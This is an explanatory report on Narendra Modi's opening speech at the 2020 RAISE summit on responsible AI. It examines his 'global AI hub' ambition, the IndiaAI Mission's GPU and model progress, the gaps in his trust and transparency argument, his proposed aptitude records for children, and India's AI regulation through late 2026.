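# Narendra Modi's opening speech at the RAISE 2020 summit and its account of responsible AI

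## The summit and what Modi said

RAISE 2020 (Responsible AI for Social Empowerment) was the Indian government's first summit on artificial intelligence. It ran online from 5 to 9 October 2020, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened it on the first evening with a short speech. He said that India wanted to become a global hub for AI, listed the public problems he hoped the technology could help with, and called for trust, transparency and accountability in its use.

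The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs India's digital policy, organised the summit with NITI Aayog (the National Institution for Transforming India), the government's policy think tank. NITI Aayog had written the 2018 national AI strategy, whose slogan was "AI for All". In the official announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *RAISE- 2020 Summit* (2020), the government promised a "global meeting of minds" on using AI for social ends in health care, farming, education and transport. The Embassy of India, Bogotá's *Virtual Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Social Empowerment (RAISE 2020)* (2020) lists the summit's five themes as Responsible AI, Data, Collaboration, Ecosystem Development and Empowering a Billion+.

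### From New Delhi in April to the internet in October

The government had planned to hold the summit in person. On 13 February 2020 two Intel policy directors, Waxman and Shanmugam (2020), in *Nivruti Rai announces Intel's support*, described an invitation-only "Global AI Summit" in New Delhi on 11 and 12 April. The formal announcement followed on 26 February, but sources differ on the dates. The National e-Governance Division (2020), a MeitY agency, called RAISE a three-day event from 10 to 12 April, while a Press Trust of India report of the same day, Business Standard's *Govt to host AI Summit 'RAISE' in April* (2020), gave 11 and 12 April. The extra day was probably for a startup contest, since the government statement reproduced in Country and Politics' *Government of India announces Maiden Summit on Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-day summit with a contest for startups beforehand.

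MeitY postponed the summit from April to 5 and 6 October because of Covid-19, as GKToday's *RAISE 2020 postponed due to coronavirus* reported on 21 March 2020. Abhishek Singh, the head of the National e-Governance Division, called the delay "a public health measure", according to Gadgets 360's *India's First Ever AI Summit RAISE 2020 Postponed Due to Coronavirus*. Modi had also been due to open the April meeting, as a Mint report reposted in Communications Today's *Coronavirus Scare* mentions.

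The Embassy of India, Cairo's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit* (2020), a notice posted on 24 September, described a five-day "Mega Virtual Summit" instead of the two-day meeting originally planned for New Delhi. The pandemic is the obvious reason for going online, but Singh's statement concerned only the postponement, and no official explanation of the online format has been found.

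### The programme and the attendance

The agenda from IndiaAI (2020), the government's AI portal, lists 48 items: 39 sessions (including the closing one), seven informal "fireside chats", a technical talk and the inauguration. IndiaAI's later tally, *How MeitY spearheaded India's AI ambitions in 2020*, also gives 48 sessions, with 85 hours of proceedings and 320 speakers and panellists from 21 countries. Subjects included farm supply chains, financial services and the future of work, and the state governments of Telangana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka each had a session on their own projects.

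The startups pitched on 6 October. In its review of the year, reposted in Kanishk Social Media's *MEITY* (2021), MeitY counted 299 entrants, of which 15 won and six received special mentions. First prize in each sector was 2 million rupees, according to Kunwar Arpit Singh's overview for the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law (2020).

*India startups leading movement on AI innovations to create solutions*, published by India Education Diary on the summit's last day, 9 October, said that more than 79,000 people from 147 countries "have participated". Ten days later, Kunwar Arpit Singh repeated the figure in much the same terms. But MeitY's year-end review called the 79,000 "registered users". That is the safer reading, because people can register for an online event without watching it, and no source gives a count of those who watched.

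### The opening evening

The inauguration began at 7 pm on 5 October. Amitabh Kant, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, had three minutes for a welcome, and a two-minute film followed. Three guests then had five minutes each: Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM; Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries; and Raj Reddy, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ravi Shankar Prasad, the minister in charge of MeitY, had the next five minutes. Modi had a 15-minute slot, from 7:25 to 7:40. Ajay Sawhney, MeitY's top civil servant, closed with a vote of thanks.

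The government issued an English text of the speech that day, and *Text of PM's address at the inauguration* (Embassy of India, Cairo, 2020) reproduces it in full. This text is the authoritative record of what Modi said.

Modi started with technology in general, which he said had changed workplaces and helped to solve "key challenges". He said that joining AI to social responsibility would give AI a "human touch". He called AI "a tribute to human intellectual power". People had used their power of thought to make tools, he said, and now those tools had acquired the power to learn and think. He said that AI and human beings, working as a team, could "do wonders for our planet".

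Modi then turned to India's record, saying that the country had led the world in learning throughout history and was now a powerhouse of IT services. Aadhaar is India's national identity number, which the state ties to each holder's fingerprints and iris scans. Modi called it the largest unique identity system in the world. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money instantly between bank accounts, and he called it the world's most innovative digital payments system. He credited this digital infrastructure with direct cash transfers to the poor and quick help during the pandemic, and he promised high-speed internet to every village. He gave no figures for any of these claims. Neither Aadhaar nor UPI is an AI system, and Modi was arguing from what India had done with digital infrastructure to what it might do with AI.

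Modi then delivered the line the speech is known for, "Now, we want India to become a global hub for AI." He said that many Indians were already working towards this and that he hoped more would join them. He named teamwork, trust, collaboration, responsibility and inclusivity as the five "core principles" guiding the approach, without pausing to explain them.

Modi was more specific about education. India had just adopted its National Education Policy 2020, which makes technology-based learning a major part of schooling. He expected natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to help with online courses in regional languages and dialects. A government scheme called Responsible AI for Youth had started in April, and he said more than 11,000 school students had finished its basic course, which was the only statistic in the speech. He also mentioned a new National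 Educational Technology Forum, virtual laboratories and the Atal Innovation Mission, a programme to encourage entrepreneurs.

He then named the National Programme on Artificial Intelligence, the only AI policy instrument in the speech. He said it would serve the "rightful use of AI for solving problems of society", with the support of "all stakeholders", and offered RAISE as a place to brainstorm about it. He gave no budget or start date.

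Modi then mostly asked questions, such as whether AI could find idle resources and move them to where there was a shortage, or bring public services to people's doors before they asked. In the longest, he asked whether parents, teachers and friends could observe each child up to adulthood and keep a record, from which a system would produce an "analytic report" on the child's aptitude.

Modi then said he saw "a big role" for AI in agriculture, health care, traffic, sewage, energy grids and disaster management, and he thought it could even be used to solve climate change. He took up a suggestion Reddy had made a few minutes earlier and asked why AI should not bridge language barriers. He wanted simple ways for it to empower "Divyang sisters and brothers" (Divyang is the Indian government's term for people with disabilities). He also asked why people should not use AI to share knowledge, since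 few things were as empowering.

He raised the subject of trust only after this. He called it a collective responsibility, to be met through algorithm transparency and accountability, and warned against AI weapons in the hands of non-state actors (groups acting for no government). He soon returned to human beings, saying that their creativity and emotions remained their "unique advantage over machines" and that even the smartest AI could not solve mankind's problems without human intellect and empathy. He said human intelligence should stay "always a few steps ahead of AI", but did not say how. He also said AI would "unlock the unique potential of each person". He ended by hoping that the next four days of discussion would help create "an Action Roadmap for Responsible AI".

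### How much of the speech concerns safeguards

Very little of it does. A hand count of the published text gives about 1,150 words in roughly 100 sentences. Leaving out the fifteen times that Modi addresses his listeners as "Friends", the words fall out like this:

| Part of the speech, in order | Words |
|---|---|
| Greeting and technology in general | 75 |
| AI and human intellect | 54 |
| India's record in learning and digital services | 163 |
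| The hub ambition and its five principles | 45 |
| Education and innovation schemes | 143 |
| National Programme on AI | 59 |
| Questions about resources and public services | 69 |
| Observing children and reporting on their aptitude | 134 |
| Sectors, from farming to climate change | 55 |
| Languages, disability and shared knowledge | 75 |
| Trust, transparency, accountability and weapons | 37 |
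| The human advantage over machines | 115 |
| Close and Action Roadmap | 107 |

The passage on trust is the shortest, at four sentences and about 3% of the text. The proposal about children is more than three times as long.

A less strict count would include six other sentences that are arguably about responsibility: the one about social responsibility at the start, the one on the five principles, the one on the "rightful use" of AI, the two about keeping ahead of machines, and the one expressing hope for a roadmap. Adding all six brings the total to 136 words, or about 12%, which is almost exactly the length of the children's passage alone.

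Word counts are a crude measure, because a ceremonial speech can make an important commitment in a single line. Still, the organisers gave responsible AI more room than Modi did, at least on paper. Of the 39 sessions on IndiaAI's agenda, eight, or about a fifth, had responsible AI, explainability, ethics, the governance of AI or data consent in their titles. That count leaves out Tamil Nadu's session on using AI in government.

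### What became of the Action Roadmap

The idea of a roadmap predated Modi's speech. On 1 October, the Indian embassy in Bogotá listed "launch an action roadmap" among the summit's aims and also wrote of a "joint plan of action" among countries. Modi said only that he expected the discussions to "help create" a roadmap, which suggests that none was ready to launch.

The last day included a session on a roadmap for AI in India, chaired by an editor from DD News, the state television news channel. Kant, Sawhney and Professor Mausam of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi took part. India Education Diary named the speakers but reported no result. MeitY's entry on RAISE in its year-end review covers speakers, registrations and startups but does not mention a roadmap. Four web searches for a published document called the Action Roadmap for Responsible AI found none. Someone may still have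 drafted it, but if the government published it, it is hard to find.

The closest thing to the document Modi had hoped for is NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), published in February, four months after the summit. It sets out seven principles for responsible AI, including transparency and accountability, and Rajiv Kumar, the think tank's vice chairman, called it "an essential roadmap for the AI ecosystem" in the foreword. The dates suggest, however, that the paper did not originate with the summit. Kumar wrote that it drew on 15 months of consultations, which would have begun around November 2019, before the government announced RAISE. NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), an earlier draft, was the text for an expert consultation on 21 July 2020, with comments due by 20 August. The February paper is presented as a continuation of the 2018 strategy and does not mention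 RAISE 2020.

The sequel, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (August 2021), looks more like a plan of action. It divides the work of applying the seven principles among government, companies and research institutions. It recommends regulation in proportion to risk, responsible-AI requirements in public purchasing, and a new advisory Council for Ethics and Technology. It has no timetable, and it does not mention RAISE either. In the foreword, Kumar did say that the prime minister had stressed the responsible use of technology, but he cited Modi's speech to the World Economic Forum's Davos summit in January 2021.

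## India as a global AI hub and "AI for All"

Modi never said what he meant by a "global hub for AI". The phrase could describe a hub for talent and services, where engineers build and run AI systems for clients abroad. It could also describe a country where hundreds of millions of people encounter AI when they bank, farm or apply for a pension, or one where companies build the leading models that others rent or copy. A country may do well at one of these and badly at the others.

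The evidence Modi gave best supports the case for India as a hub for AI talent and services. A country with so many programmers and so many foreign clients for its IT companies has a head start in selling AI work. Aadhaar and UPI are better evidence that AI could be widely used in India, since they show that the country can get a digital system to an enormous population, and an AI service could use the same identity checks and payment channels. Village internet would also help AI services reach people, though Modi described full coverage as an aim. None of this is evidence about whether India can build leading models, which takes advanced chips, strong research groups and a great deal of money, and Modi mentioned none of these.

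NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* had been franker in 2018. It conceded that India was "some distance away" from consistently producing pioneering AI and described the country's AI research as still in its infancy. It proposed that India exploit the "late-movers' advantage" by adapting technology invented elsewhere while building up its own research. India would offer what worked to other developing countries, serving as their "Garage". The plan was mainly for India to become a hub for applying AI, with leading research as a long-term hope.

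### Did Aadhaar bring services to the poor?

Modi claimed that Aadhaar had helped the poor. The most useful evidence on this comes from food rations, so it tests his general point about services, not the cash transfers he mentioned. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied what happened when the eastern state of Jharkhand introduced stricter biometric checks in India's largest welfare programme, which supplies subsidised grain. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point.

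Jharkhand had made two changes. Ration shops began to check customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, and the state later started to "reconcile" its accounts, sending each shop less grain if the electronic records suggested that it should still have some in stock. Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the three economists' reply to their critics, reports that the biometric checks on their own did not reduce the diversion of grain or make things better for customers. They made rations more costly to collect and increased exclusion by 2.4%, mostly among households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar numbers. The fall in corruption therefore came from the reconciliation, although the state needed the shops' electronic records to do it.

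The government's best-known defence of Aadhaar was its reply to a September 2023 report by the credit-rating company Moody's. The report said that the system often led to denials of service, and it doubted that biometric checks were reliable for manual labourers in hot, humid places. MeitY's response, Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar, the most trusted digital ID in the world* (2023), dismissed these opinions as baseless. The ministry wrote that over a billion Indians had used Aadhaar to identify themselves more than 100 billion times, and that Moody's had cited no data. According to ThePrint, the ministry also said that workers on the national rural jobs scheme receive their wages in their bank accounts without any biometric check, and that people can use an iris or face scan instead of a fingerprint.

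These are reasonable points against Moody's, but they do not refute the Jharkhand findings. People collecting grain, unlike people receiving wages, did have to prove who they were. An iris scan does not help a household whose ration card has no Aadhaar number linked to it. The figure of 100 billion successful checks measures how much people use the system, not how many people it has turned away. Modi was right that Aadhaar works at a huge scale, but at that scale even a low rate of wrongful refusal affects many people. The same would be true of AI in public services.

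None of this research concerns UPI, which has a plainer limit: it helps only people who have a bank account.

### Where "AI for All" came from

The phrase "AI for All" does not appear in the published text of the speech. It comes from the 2018 strategy, where NITI Aayog wrote it as a hashtag, #AIforAll, and called it India's "brand" of AI leadership. NITI Aayog defined it loosely as "technology leadership in AI for achieving the greater good".

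The reasoning behind "AI for All" was that some uses of AI would benefit society a great deal without making much money, so private companies would neglect them and the government would have to take the lead. Agriculture was the main example. NITI Aayog chose five sectors on this basis: health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport. Modi did not use the slogan at RAISE, but he touched on all five sectors.

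On 3 October 2020, two days before the speech, the government's Press Information Bureau announced that Modi planned to use AI for inclusive development, "representing the country's 'AI for All' strategy". Anyone who read that and then followed the summit could easily have thought he used the phrase in his speech.

Modi had adopted the phrase "AI for All" by December 2023, when he spoke to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international group of governments. He described Indian policies as "inspired by the spirit of 'AI for all'", according to the text on PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, and tied the phrase to his political slogan, *Sabka Saath, Sabka Vikas* (roughly, "with everyone, development for everyone"). He may have used the phrase earlier, but he did not use it in the RAISE speech.

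### What Modi meant by empowerment

Modi used "empower" loosely at RAISE, even applying it to "agriculture, healthcare". Sometimes he meant better public services, such as help that reaches people's doors promptly. These are valuable, but getting a payment sooner doesn't give people more skill or say in the matter. Wider access to knowledge empowers them more, because a farmer who can get advice in her own language can judge it and act on it. This was the point of his remarks on translation and regional-language courses. Most ambitiously, he wanted AI to help people "increase their own capacities", and he named disabled people in particular.

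Modi had said most of this before, when he opened the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Mumbai on 18 February 2018. According to the text on his website, narendramodi.in, he asked whether India could take the lead in AI that was "less about making humans redundant and more about enhancing human abilities". He asked for AI that would make conversation easier across India's languages and dialects, and for AI and robotics that would help disabled people to "bring out their true potential". In the RAISE speech he repeated, almost word for word, a line from 2018 about keeping pace with emerging technologies for people's benefit.

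In 2018 Modi addressed job losses, which he did not mention at RAISE. He said that fears of human redundancy were not unfounded, but argued that new opportunities had always outnumbered the lost ones. He was also more concrete in 2018, asking for help with the shortage of teachers, with farmers' decisions about when to sow, and with detecting illness before symptoms appear. He wanted India to lead in AI that expands what people can do. By 2020 he wanted India to become a global AI hub, a different ambition that it could achieve without leading in that kind of AI.

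Responsible AI for Youth, the only programme for which Modi cited a result, does aim at individual capacity, because it teaches school students to build AI projects. He said it started in April, and the official summary of the speech, PMINDIA's *India to become global hub for Artificial Intelligence*, repeats that date, but it looks wrong. NDTV's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Website Launched* (2020) reported on 30 May that the programme started that day, alongside the government's AI portal. Preparations may have begun in April, before the public launch. LatestLaws' *Ravi Shankar Prasad launches India's National Artificial Intelligence Portal* quotes the ministry's launch statement, which describes the programme as a joint project of the National e-Governance Division and Intel India.

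### Keeping human intelligence "a few steps ahead"

Modi's wish that human intelligence should always stay "a few steps ahead of AI" now looks unrealistic if he meant ability. By late 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mathematics is creative work, so creativity no longer reliably separates human intelligence from AI either. His other claim, that AI cannot solve mankind's problems without human intellect and empathy, has held up better, partly because many of those problems are political.

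Modi framed the matter differently at the India AI Impact Summit, which the government held in New Delhi in February 2026. He told delegates to give AI "the open sky" but to keep command in human hands. In the speech, published on PMINDIA, he compared AI to a GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. He also spoke of an era in which humans and intelligent systems "co-create, co-work, and co-evolve". At a leaders' session during the summit, he raised the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine with a single goal uses up the world's resources to achieve it.

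This is a claim about control, and people can in principle stay in control of something cleverer than they are. The GPS comparison also shows why that is hard, since drivers who do not know the area can overrule the machine but have little basis for doing so.

### From the National Programme to the IndiaAI Mission

At RAISE, Modi spoke of the National Programme on Artificial Intelligence as something to come. The finance minister had given NITI Aayog the job of establishing such a programme more than two years earlier, in the 2018–19 budget speech. The think tank had deliberately left execution and costs out of its strategy, pending wider consultation. In December 2023, Modi told the Global Partnership summit that the government had started the programme, but did not say when it had started or what it had done. He also announced that an "AI mission" would follow, chiefly to provide computing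 power to startups and other innovators.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees and a target of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. At the February 2026 summit, Modi said that 38,000 GPUs were already available and that India would add 24,000 more within six months, according to PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The mission had also shared more than 7,500 datasets and 270 AI models through a national platform called AIKosh.

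On 17 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India’s AI Moment* (2026). In late March, a statement on the website of the government's Digital India programme still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand". In July, Vaishnaw assured business leaders in Hyderabad that capacity would grow, the Times of Oman reported in *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

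Modi's six-month deadline for adding 24,000 GPUs passed in August. According to an undated trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, the ministry has "reportedly" added all of them, bringing the total to 62,000. But that total equals the existing stock plus the number Modi promised, and no official confirmation was found. In October, officials were still describing a bidding round that would add 10,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government most likely missed the deadline.

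Demand may be a bigger problem than supply. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard, even though users paid a subsidized 65 rupees an hour in February, when suppliers' lowest bids had averaged nearly 115. The government intends to let suppliers sell spare capacity worldwide at commercial rates. In the latest round, it will also buy five years of GPU time up front and allocate it as startups and researchers apply, so that taxpayers rather than suppliers bear the risk of idle chips.

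A junior minister gave parliament similar evidence in August 2026. The government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted them 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to the news agency report *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026). Running continuously, 38,000 GPUs would use that many hours in about ten days. The total may exclude the teams building India's own large models, which the minister listed separately and whose share could be substantial. He also said that public institutions were using 20 AI solutions from the government's hackathons and challenges, a modest number for a country that wants to use AI at scale.

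### Indian-language models

The language aim has produced more visible results. In July 2022 the government launched Bhashini, a programme to build translation and speech tools for Indian languages. The work was evidently unfinished in December 2023, when Modi was still asking experts to consider how AI could make digital services available in local languages.

The IndiaAI Mission then paid for models as well as chips. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. The startup Sarvam AI had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Gnani.AI had a speech-to-speech model, and BharatGen had multilingual ones. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* relays the claim that some of these beat leading models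 on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. If that is true, it is a real achievement, and closer to what Modi asked for in 2018 than a general-purpose rival to the American models would be. But it is a narrow achievement, because a model that leads on Indian documents can still trail on almost all other tasks.

### India's standing in 2026

Modi made a fuller case for India as an AI hub in February 2026 than at RAISE, where he gave the idea a single line. He called India "a natural hub for affordable, scalable, and secure AI solutions", citing its data centres, IT industry and startups, and argued that any model that succeeds in India could work globally. He invited his audience to "Design and Develop in India" and deliver to the world. His case covers all the kinds of hub, but India has not advanced equally in each.

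Foreign companies are putting up much of the money. The Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Modi Pitches India as an AI Hub at International Summit* (2026) lists $17.5 billion from Microsoft over four years, $15 billion from Google over five, and $35 billion from Amazon by 2030, though not all of this is for AI alone. The companies are drawn partly by India's nearly one billion internet users. India is therefore becoming a major host for foreign companies' AI, a role that Modi did not mention in 2020. According to the same report, India lags in developing its own large models because it lacks advanced chips and data centres and has hundreds of languages to cover.

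Independent counts support this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of "notable" models kept by the research group Epoch AI, which picks them for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates. The United States produced 50 such models in 2025, China 30, South Korea five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. India is not on the report's chart, but the chart covers only selected places, so this does not prove that India had none. No Indian organisation appears on a companion chart of 20 organisations either, though some of those listed had just one notable model.

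Indian officials prefer another Stanford measure, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranked India third in the world in November 2025, though far behind the United States and China. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. The tool combines 42 indicators, including research, economic strength, infrastructure, policy and public opinion, so a country with many programmers and an active government can rank high without a leading model. The minister who cited the ranking in parliament added that India was the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, a sign of strength in talent, where Modi's case was strongest in 2020.

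## Trust, transparency and accountability in algorithms

Modi's passage on trust was 37 words long. Three of its four sentences make up an argument, and the other is a separate warning about weapons. In the text from the Embassy of India, Cairo, he spoke of a "collective responsibility to ensure trust in how AI is used". He called algorithm transparency "key to establishing this Trust" and said that accountability was equally important. He did not define his terms or give reasons.

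### Does the argument hold up?

Public trust in a system can differ from how trustworthy the system is. A good advertising campaign can raise trust without anyone improving the software, but a system is trustworthy if it does its job reliably and fairly, whatever the public thinks. If a welfare system wrongly turns away one applicant in ten, people ought to trust it less, and a government that talked them out of their doubts would be doing harm. Modi probably wanted to ensure deserved trust, since transparency and accountability are ways of earning it. But he did not always make this distinction. In December 2023 he told the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence that "we have to convince people around the world" that AI is for their benefit, according to PMINDIA.

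He also asked for trust in how people use AI, but for transparency about algorithms. Publishing an algorithm may explain very little. Sarvam AI's larger model has 105 billion parameters, and reading them all would not show someone why the model had rejected a particular application. The applicant needs to know that a machine was involved, what information it used, how often it is wrong and for whom.

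Published code is still useful to specialists, who can look for security holes and test for bias. Modi made this case in February 2026, saying that with open code "millions of young minds" could make AI safer and better, as PMINDIA records. This is a good argument for open code, but later improvements do not help people the current version has already rejected.

The phrase "collective responsibility" is a problem for accountability because a duty shared by everyone does not identify who must answer for a failure. If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the developer can blame the hospital, the hospital the doctor, and the doctor the software. Modi can be read more charitably as saying that society as a whole must set up a system in which particular people answer for particular decisions. On that reading, his sentence about accountability corrects the one about collective responsibility,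 though he left it to others to say who those people are.

Modi's defenders can argue that an opening speech sets a direction and leaves the rules to later documents. The first of these came in 2021, when NITI Aayog published seven principles and a plan for applying them. It then paid the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank in New Delhi, to test the principles on facial recognition, and published the study as *Responsible AI for All* (2024).

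This is a fair defence of the missing definitions, but less so of the missing safeguards, because Modi went into detail when he wanted to and his most detailed proposal badly needed safeguards.

### A record of every child

Modi's idea of observing children up to adulthood responded to a real problem, that "the right person ends up at the wrong place". He wanted children to observe themselves too, and thought the resulting "analytic report on the aptitude of each child" would help them find their natural calling. He also expected such "human resource mapping" to bring lasting benefits "in governments and businesses".

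Modi phrased most of this as questions, so it was an idea and not a policy. But he did not mention consent, who would keep the record, or any way for a child to correct it or have it deleted.

The proposal's two purposes, helping a child find a calling and helping governments and businesses, conflict. The first requires only the child and perhaps the parents to read the report, while the second would presumably require officials and employers to read it too, or at least see statistics drawn from it. A pupil who would happily tell a teacher how much she hates arithmetic might keep quiet if a future employer could find out.

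Aptitude reports would also be wrong quite often, even if the system were good. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 children, 50 have a certain talent. The reports correctly flag 40 of them, but also wrongly flag 95 of the other 950.

| Hypothetical example | Flagged as talented | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the talent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

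The report is right about 895 children, so the company selling it could truthfully call it almost 90% accurate. But only 40 of the 135 children it flags, about 30%, have the talent. So many children lack the talent that wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces more false flags than correct ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since a report that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.

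How much the errors matter depends on what adults do with the report. If flagged children get some free music lessons, the 95 mistakes do little harm and may even be welcome. If a school reserves its music places for flagged children, the ten children the report missed lose their chance. Nobody is likely to notice the mistake, because children who never had lessons will seem to have no talent.

Transparency would mean giving families information that they could not get from published code. They would need to know that the record exists, who writes it, who reads it and what it predicts. They would also need the 30% figure as well as the flattering one, and separate figures for girls and boys and for different castes and languages, in case the report is worse for some of them.

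Accountability would mean that a named body, such as a state education board, had to answer for the report. Children could see and challenge their entries, and a person with the power to overrule the system would review disputed cases. The board would also have to undo the damage, for instance by reconsidering a refused school place, and delete the record on request. Families need transparency as well as accountability, because parents cannot appeal if they have never heard of the report, and knowing its error rate does not help them change a result without a right of appeal.

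In February 2026 Modi said that AI must not reduce people to "mere data points or raw material", and that for children it should be "child-safe and family-guided". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier proposal for "human resource mapping", which he did not mention, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind. He also said that data belongs to those who generate it. That principle would not clearly settle who owns a teacher's notes about a pupil, because the teacher writes them but they describe the pupil's life.

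### Weapons and "rogue elements"

The only misuse Modi named in the trust passage was the weaponisation of AI by "Non-State Actors". He did not mention AI weapons held by governments.

Modi's emphasis on non-state actors has some merit, because terrorist groups don't sign treaties and are harder to deter than governments. But governments have far more money, engineers and weapons, so a policy aimed only at non-state actors would miss much of the danger. In 2026, Modi likened AI to nuclear power, whose "destructive force" the world had seen. That comparison also suggests that states are a danger, since a state dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

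Ravi Shankar Prasad, the MeitY minister, wrote at more length about the risks in *AI: A force for social empowerment*, an article published shortly before the summit. He said that algorithms must be free of bias. He wanted facial recognition without racial or ethnic bias, and news and social media systems that did not favour any political ideology. On privacy, he pointed to a data protection bill then before Parliament and to the government's recent action against certain mobile apps.

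Prasad then warned that "rogue elements" anywhere in the world could disrupt the peace of other societies. He said, without giving evidence, that this had happened during the Delhi riots and the protests against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, a 2019 law that eased citizenship for some migrants but not for Muslims.

Prasad, a senior minister, was thinking of misuse that week mostly as something that companies and hostile outsiders do. He wrote before the speech and did not discuss AI weapons, so none of this establishes what Modi meant.

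Critics of the government draw the opposite lesson from the same protests. In *India's Global AI Pitch Masks A Troubling Reality At Home*, Tavishi (2026) writes that Delhi Police used a facial recognition system it had bought to search for missing children on people protesting against the citizenship law. Tavishi works for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group strongly critical of Modi. If the account is right, officials could just as easily find new uses for a record of children's aptitudes.

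### From graded audits to the "glass box"

Modi gave a fuller account of trust at the Global Partnership summit in December 2023. He said that making data and algorithms transparent and free from bias would be "a good start", but that trust would also depend on retraining workers, protecting people's data and giving poorer countries a part in developing AI. This improves on the 2020 version, because people have better reasons to trust AI that visibly benefits them than AI they can only inspect.

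He also asked, without presenting a plan, whether auditors could grade AI tools red, yellow or green "based on their capabilities". Capability is the wrong thing to grade if the aim is to catch every harmful use. An aptitude report on children doesn't need very advanced AI and might well be graded green, but the harm would come from how schools and employers used it. Grading by capability makes more sense for another danger he raised in the speech, that terrorists might obtain AI tools or AI-equipped weapons.

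By then his list of dangers also included deepfakes, cyberattacks and data theft. He again named terrorists but no governments. His proposed remedy was broader than his warning. He wanted a global framework for ethical AI, with "protocols for testing and deployment" of high-risk and frontier tools. Such protocols could apply to the most powerful companies, and to governments that agreed to them.

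In February 2026 Modi called for a "glass box" instead of a "black box". According to the official summary on PMINDIA, he wanted AI platforms to make their safety rules visible and verifiable, and said this would ensure accountability. He had moved from transparent algorithms to transparent rules, which is a more practical aim. A company can publish what its model should refuse to do, and outsiders can test whether it does, without anyone having to understand all the parameters.

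Visible rules make a company accountable only if somebody checks that it follows them and can punish it if it doesn't. Modi came closer to this in his main speech at the summit, where he defined accountable governance as "transparent rules and robust oversight", though he did not say who would provide the oversight.

### What Indian rules require in late 2026

India still has no general law on AI. On 5 November 2025, MeitY issued AI governance guidelines with seven principles of their own. Six weeks later, the government told the upper house of Parliament that it did not need a single AI law at that stage. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), the government reasoned that existing laws and industry regulators could deal with many of the risks.

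This is a respectable position, because a regulator that already knows an industry may judge its AI better than a new agency would. The telecoms regulator, for example, published draft guidelines on responsible AI on 30 October 2026 (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*).

The objection to the general guidelines is that nobody has to follow them. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) criticises them for requiring neither transparency nor an assessment before a system goes into use, which lets officials deploy AI first and answer questions later. A bill on AI ethics and accountability would have required bias audits and a way to lodge grievances, but Parliament had not passed it when the article appeared in April. The government was meanwhile funding research, including eight projects on subjects such as bias and explainable AI, which may give auditors better tools but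 does not require anyone to accept an audit.

Global Voices also describes a failure in a national nutrition programme meant to feed about 47 million pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children. In July 2025 the programme began to identify recipients by scanning their faces. The software compared the scans with Aadhaar photographs that could be years old, and it failed to recognise some women whose faces had changed through pregnancy, illness or age. Global Voices writes that almost half the intended recipients had gone without food by the end of the year, and blames the software. The share who went without food because of the software may be lower, since that is a lot to attribute to one cause. Still, a woman turned away this way needs an official who can confirm her identity and hand over the food, and access to the source code would not help her.

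The government changed its mind about an AI law during 2026. On 9 July S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said it would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Krishnan wanted mandatory guardrails for AI platforms but warned that "regulation shouldn't stifle innovation", quoted in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

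On 8 October Vaishnaw, the current MeitY minister, promised a consultation paper within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law. The paper had still not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The models are unlikely to stop changing while the ministry drafts, so their fast progress is a better reason to write rules that can change than to wait.

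India passed a data protection law in 2023, but much of it is not yet in force. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and is phasing them in until May 2027, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Sharma, in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, gives 13 May 2027 as the date the main rules take full effect.

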